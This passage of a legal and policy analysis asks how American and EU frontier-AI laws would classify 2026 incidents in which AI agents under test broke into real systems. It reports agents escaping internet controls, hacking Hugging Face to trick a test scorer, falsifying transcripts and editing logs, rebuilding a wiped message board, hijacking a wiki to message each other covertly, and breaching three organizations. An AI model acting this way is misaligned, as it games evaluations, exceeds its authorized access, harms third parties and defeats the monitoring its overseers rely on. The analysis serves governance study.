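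Cimino replied that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves the states entirely free to regulate. He promised to clarify that states could still regulate evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down a model, and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. A weak federal law might still help the many states that have no frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois would lose more than they gained.

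### Who can revise the definition

Only legislators can change the casualty and damage figures in these laws. Officials can change some of the words around them, and their powers differ:

- California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must then pass a bill.
- New York's amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to carry out the act. A rule could clarify "serious injury", but it couldn't replace 50 with 20, because an agency can't override a statute.
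- The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and update the criteria for designating models, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The definition of systemic risk itself can change only through new legislation.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them.

The federal provision contradicts itself. It requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will best cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. But if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover that developer, even after identifying the problem in the review that the bill requires every two years.

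The Under Secretary would have more influence through the rules on frameworks, which must set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. These rules could, for example, require every developer to test for a particular capability, which would make the definition's meaning more precise without changing its wording. Anthropic's draft contains almost no comparable power, according to Bullock.

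### Whether the duties have changed conduct

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, with little evidence that it had changed what developers do. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with it. But several companies, including Anthropic, had published safety policies before any law required them, so a framework is weak evidence that the act changed a developer's behavior. Better evidence would be a developer that delayed a model or added a safeguard because of the act.

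The number of incident reports isn't public. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual summary in 2027, with anonymous and combined figures. A low count could mean either that developers had few serious incidents or that they had many that the definition left out, because the act excludes most thefts of weights and losses of control that injure nobody.

No fine under SB 53 had been reported by 2 December. The largest case against a frontier developer in California, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November, relies on older laws. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the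 suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit makes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, although a plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes. The choice of law greatly affects the fines. Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, compared with $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53. A court could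 count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a false statement misled.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine. Under the older laws, he also doesn't need to prove a risk of more than 50 casualties. The four nonprofits also used the unfair competition law. They had little alternative, because private parties can't sue a developer under SB 53 for failing to publish or report.

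OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings since July. SB 53's sponsors wanted changes like these, but the changes followed a widely reported attack, so it is hard to attribute them to the act.

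## How the definitions apply to AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, frontier models under test broke into computer systems they were not authorized to enter. Three incidents from that year are useful for testing the definitions because in each, a model exceeded its authorized scope, and the texts classify the events quite differently.

### The three incidents

The best-documented incident is the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, with their safeguards reduced and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got online anyway, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers in search of answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this.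 According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

That investigation, by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so much of what is known about those comes from OpenAI.

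The dates matter for the reporting rules. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming the attacker. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. But in late May, one of its teams had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

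OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest breach dated from April, and Anthropic had found all three breaches by 24 July. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*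 (2026).

In the remaining incident, in June, a model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access alone leaves several legal questions open, such as whether the model copied any records, so most of the answers for this incident are conditional.

### One reading of the texts

The answers in the table are interpretations, not official findings, except for the Californian officials' view of the Hugging Face attack. No court has ruled on any of them. The answers on the FRONTIER Act assume that the July bill had already been law.

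| Question | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm above the American thresholds? | No | Not from access alone | No sign of it |
| Cause on the American lists? | Yes, an unsupervised cyberattack and probably evasion of control | Probably, if nobody was supervising the model | Probably a cyberattack; evasion of control is doubtful |
| Frontier model under American law? | Almost certainly | Depends on training compute | Very probably |
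| Foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe? | Arguable, especially after late May | Depends on what else the model could do | Arguable |
| Report due under SB 53? | State officials said no; the deception clause leaves some doubt | Not without an injury or qualifying deception | Probably not |
| Report due under the FRONTIER Act? | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes, if its developer or user had lost control | Doubtful |
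| Specified risk in the EU Code? | Cyber offense and loss of control | Cyber offense, if the model could attack on a large scale | Cyber offense |
| Report due to the EU AI Office? | Doubtful for the unreleased model, possible for GPT-5.6 Sol | Depends on the harm and on whether the model was on the EU market | Depends on whether each model was on the EU market |

### Harm and cause

The Hugging Face attack falls far short of SB 53's harm threshold. It caused no known injuries, and it is doubtful that the copied data counts as lost property, since Hugging Face kept it. Even if the full cleanup cost counted, it would have to exceed $1 billion to meet the threshold.

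The cause is much clearer. OpenAI describes the behavior as dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. The evidence of what they understood is also unusually good, because one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued to get the solution. If a court inferred a model's intent from its records, as a jury would a person's, that note would support a finding of theft. That finding isn't needed, though, because a cyberattack is on the list whatever the model intended.

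Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify. First, SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", and a person who broke into a real company honestly believing it was a practice target might lack the intent that hacking crimes require. The better reading is that the word describes what happened to the target, because the statute applies its comparison with human crimes only to other conduct. Second, Anthropic's models used an internet connection that someone had mistakenly given them, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat a restriction to get theirs, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic's models evaded control.

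Under the federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so it is slightly unclear whether the definition covers research models that never leave the company. But the bill covers internal use in several other places, so a court would probably include them.

### Whether the models posed a catastrophic risk

A small incident can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the American definition covers what a model might do as well as what it has done. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters without human guidance. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence released, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide by the White House's estimate, so a cyberattack can realistically cost more than $1 billion. The remaining question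 is whether OpenAI's model could plausibly have caused one that large.

One reason to doubt it is that the agents were trying to get test answers, not to destroy anything. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, also describes the attack as "quite attenuated" from the mass injury or damage in the statute. But an agent with that access could have done great damage by mistake or while pursuing a different goal. The argument for foreseeability also became much stronger in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents bypass the restrictions.

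If the risk was foreseeable and material, SB 53's duties on internal use applied to OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The risk summaries OpenAI had to send the Office of Emergency Services are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the events of May in them.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. This was deliberate, since one amendment to the bill, listed in a 2025 California Legislature analysis, limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The California State Assembly had described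 the purpose of reporting more broadly, as tracking "severe or high-risk events".

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is the only one that might cover the attack. The act's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

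Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators partly answered that question in August. They found falsified records of the agents' actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, and agents also tried to edit logs after the event. But the falsified records were all easy-to-notice tests, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

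An agent that meant to fool only a scoring program could still meet the clause, which requires deceptive techniques against the developer that subvert its "controls or monitoring". A developer relies on transcripts and logs to find out what its model did, so an agent that falsifies them weakens the monitoring whether it meant to fool a person or a program. OpenAI could reply that the real transcripts survived, so the agents did not subvert its controls or monitoring.

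The clause also requires that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. They object that a developer may have to investigate an incident fully before it can tell whether the incident is reportable, although the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Snow's answer is therefore more likely to be right, but he gave it sixteen days before the investigators published their findings, and it doesn't bind a court.

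Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the conduct, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument that the link to such a harm was too weak.

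Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself, since AGORA's text of SB 53 requires the state to accept reports from members of the public. But the same definition applies to those reports, and officials may review them but don't have to.

### The same events under the federal bill

The Hugging Face attack almost certainly qualifies as a loss of control, which the FRONTIER Act bill would make reportable even without an injury. OpenAI's agents defeated restrictions, rebuilt their message board after the company had wiped it, and operated on other companies' systems for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

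The bill's 72-hour deadline would depend on which discovery started the 72 hours. If the alert of 19 July did, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI made the incident public. If what the team saw in late May was enough, the report would have been due about six weeks before the attack. Companies are generally responsible for what their employees learn at work, even if the information never reaches an executive. OpenAI could answer that the team had seen scattered violations and not a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define.

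A report in May would have told an official about the message board at a time when OpenAI's own security leaders didn't know it existed. The official could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about it, though the report alone wouldn't have stopped the attack.

The bill works less well for Anthropic's breaches. The models attacked targets as intended, but the targets were real. Anthropic could presumably have stopped each run at any time if it had known there was a problem. On a narrow reading, a developer that can still stop a run hasn't lost control, so three break-ins at real organizations would go unreported. On a broader reading, a developer that doesn't know where its model is operating can't be directing it reliably. Congress could avoid the dispute by making a model's unauthorized access to someone else's computer system a separate kind of incident.

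No deadline would have helped with the April breach in time, because Anthropic found it only in July.

### Whether the EU rules applied

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack likely falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies only afterwards. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the same gap.

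This reading is probably correct for the research model. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose. OpenAI didn't plan to test anything on Hugging Face. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used solely for research and development before release.

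The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the exemption for testing before market release wouldn't apply, but the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might apply. A twentieth of the activity could then be reportable while the rest was not, although all the agents took part in the same attack. Similarly, a breach by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 might be reportable if it happened the day after release but not the day before.

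Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is apt because the most demanding tests of a new model usually happen before its release.

The definitions also differ on where the harm must occur, which matters for the Australian incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill don't specify where the victims must be, so 51 injuries in Sydney would count. The EU definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the Union market, and access to one Australian portal has no obvious effect there. The incident would still be evidence that the model could do the same to a European health service.

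The kind of harm also matters more in the Medicare case than in the other two. If a model copied a million patients' records, nobody would be injured as the American definitions use the word, and the value of the records as property would be debatable. The EU Code counts serious harm to people's rights. It also covers a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that a model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), though access alone would not qualify. Australian privacy law can require the body that holds the records to notify patients of a serious breach, but it does not place that duty on the model's developer.

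The Commission could do little to enforce any of this at the time, because all three incidents happened before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### The report that OpenAI did file

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report in Brussels, about a different event. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but not its date, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. TNW's earlier article *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into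 any of the Code's categories.

The takeover of an abandoned website therefore led to a confirmed report, while the far more serious attack on Hugging Face may not have required one. OpenAI may still have filed a report about Hugging Face. Reports under the Act go to officials, not the public, and California's are also confidential.

### The case against treating small events as catastrophes

An attack that injured nobody and caused limited damage is not a catastrophe, and there are good reasons not to regulate it as one. Other laws already cover ordinary break-ins, and if every break-in counted as a catastrophe, officials could overlook the few events that might have killed people. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

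Heavy consequences could also discourage testing. OpenAI and Anthropic learned what their models would do by running difficult evaluations, and a company that risked a penalty for each bad result would have a reason to run easier ones. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) similarly warns that badly drawn rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave government and industry less informed.

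These are strong arguments against halting a model or fining its developer over a small event, but weaker ones against requiring a short report. The Commission already tells providers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a legislature could add that a prompt report can't be the basis for a fine.

Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. OpenAI published quickly once it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and that led Anthropic to find three breaches it had missed. But outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, and Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before saying anything, according to TNW.

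The Hugging Face attack was also more significant than its small amount of damage suggests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that it should be a wake-up call on loss of control because it was unintended, had no human in the loop and did real harm. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". SB 53's harm-based categories can't account for an incident's significance as a warning.

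Arnold and Llerena propose separating the two purposes. Light reporting duties would cover any event likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected capability or a failed security control, while heavier duties would still depend on the narrow categories. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a brief notice and explain later. Their proposal would also give agencies the power to demand details. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have met those requirements without mentioning what its staff had seen in May.
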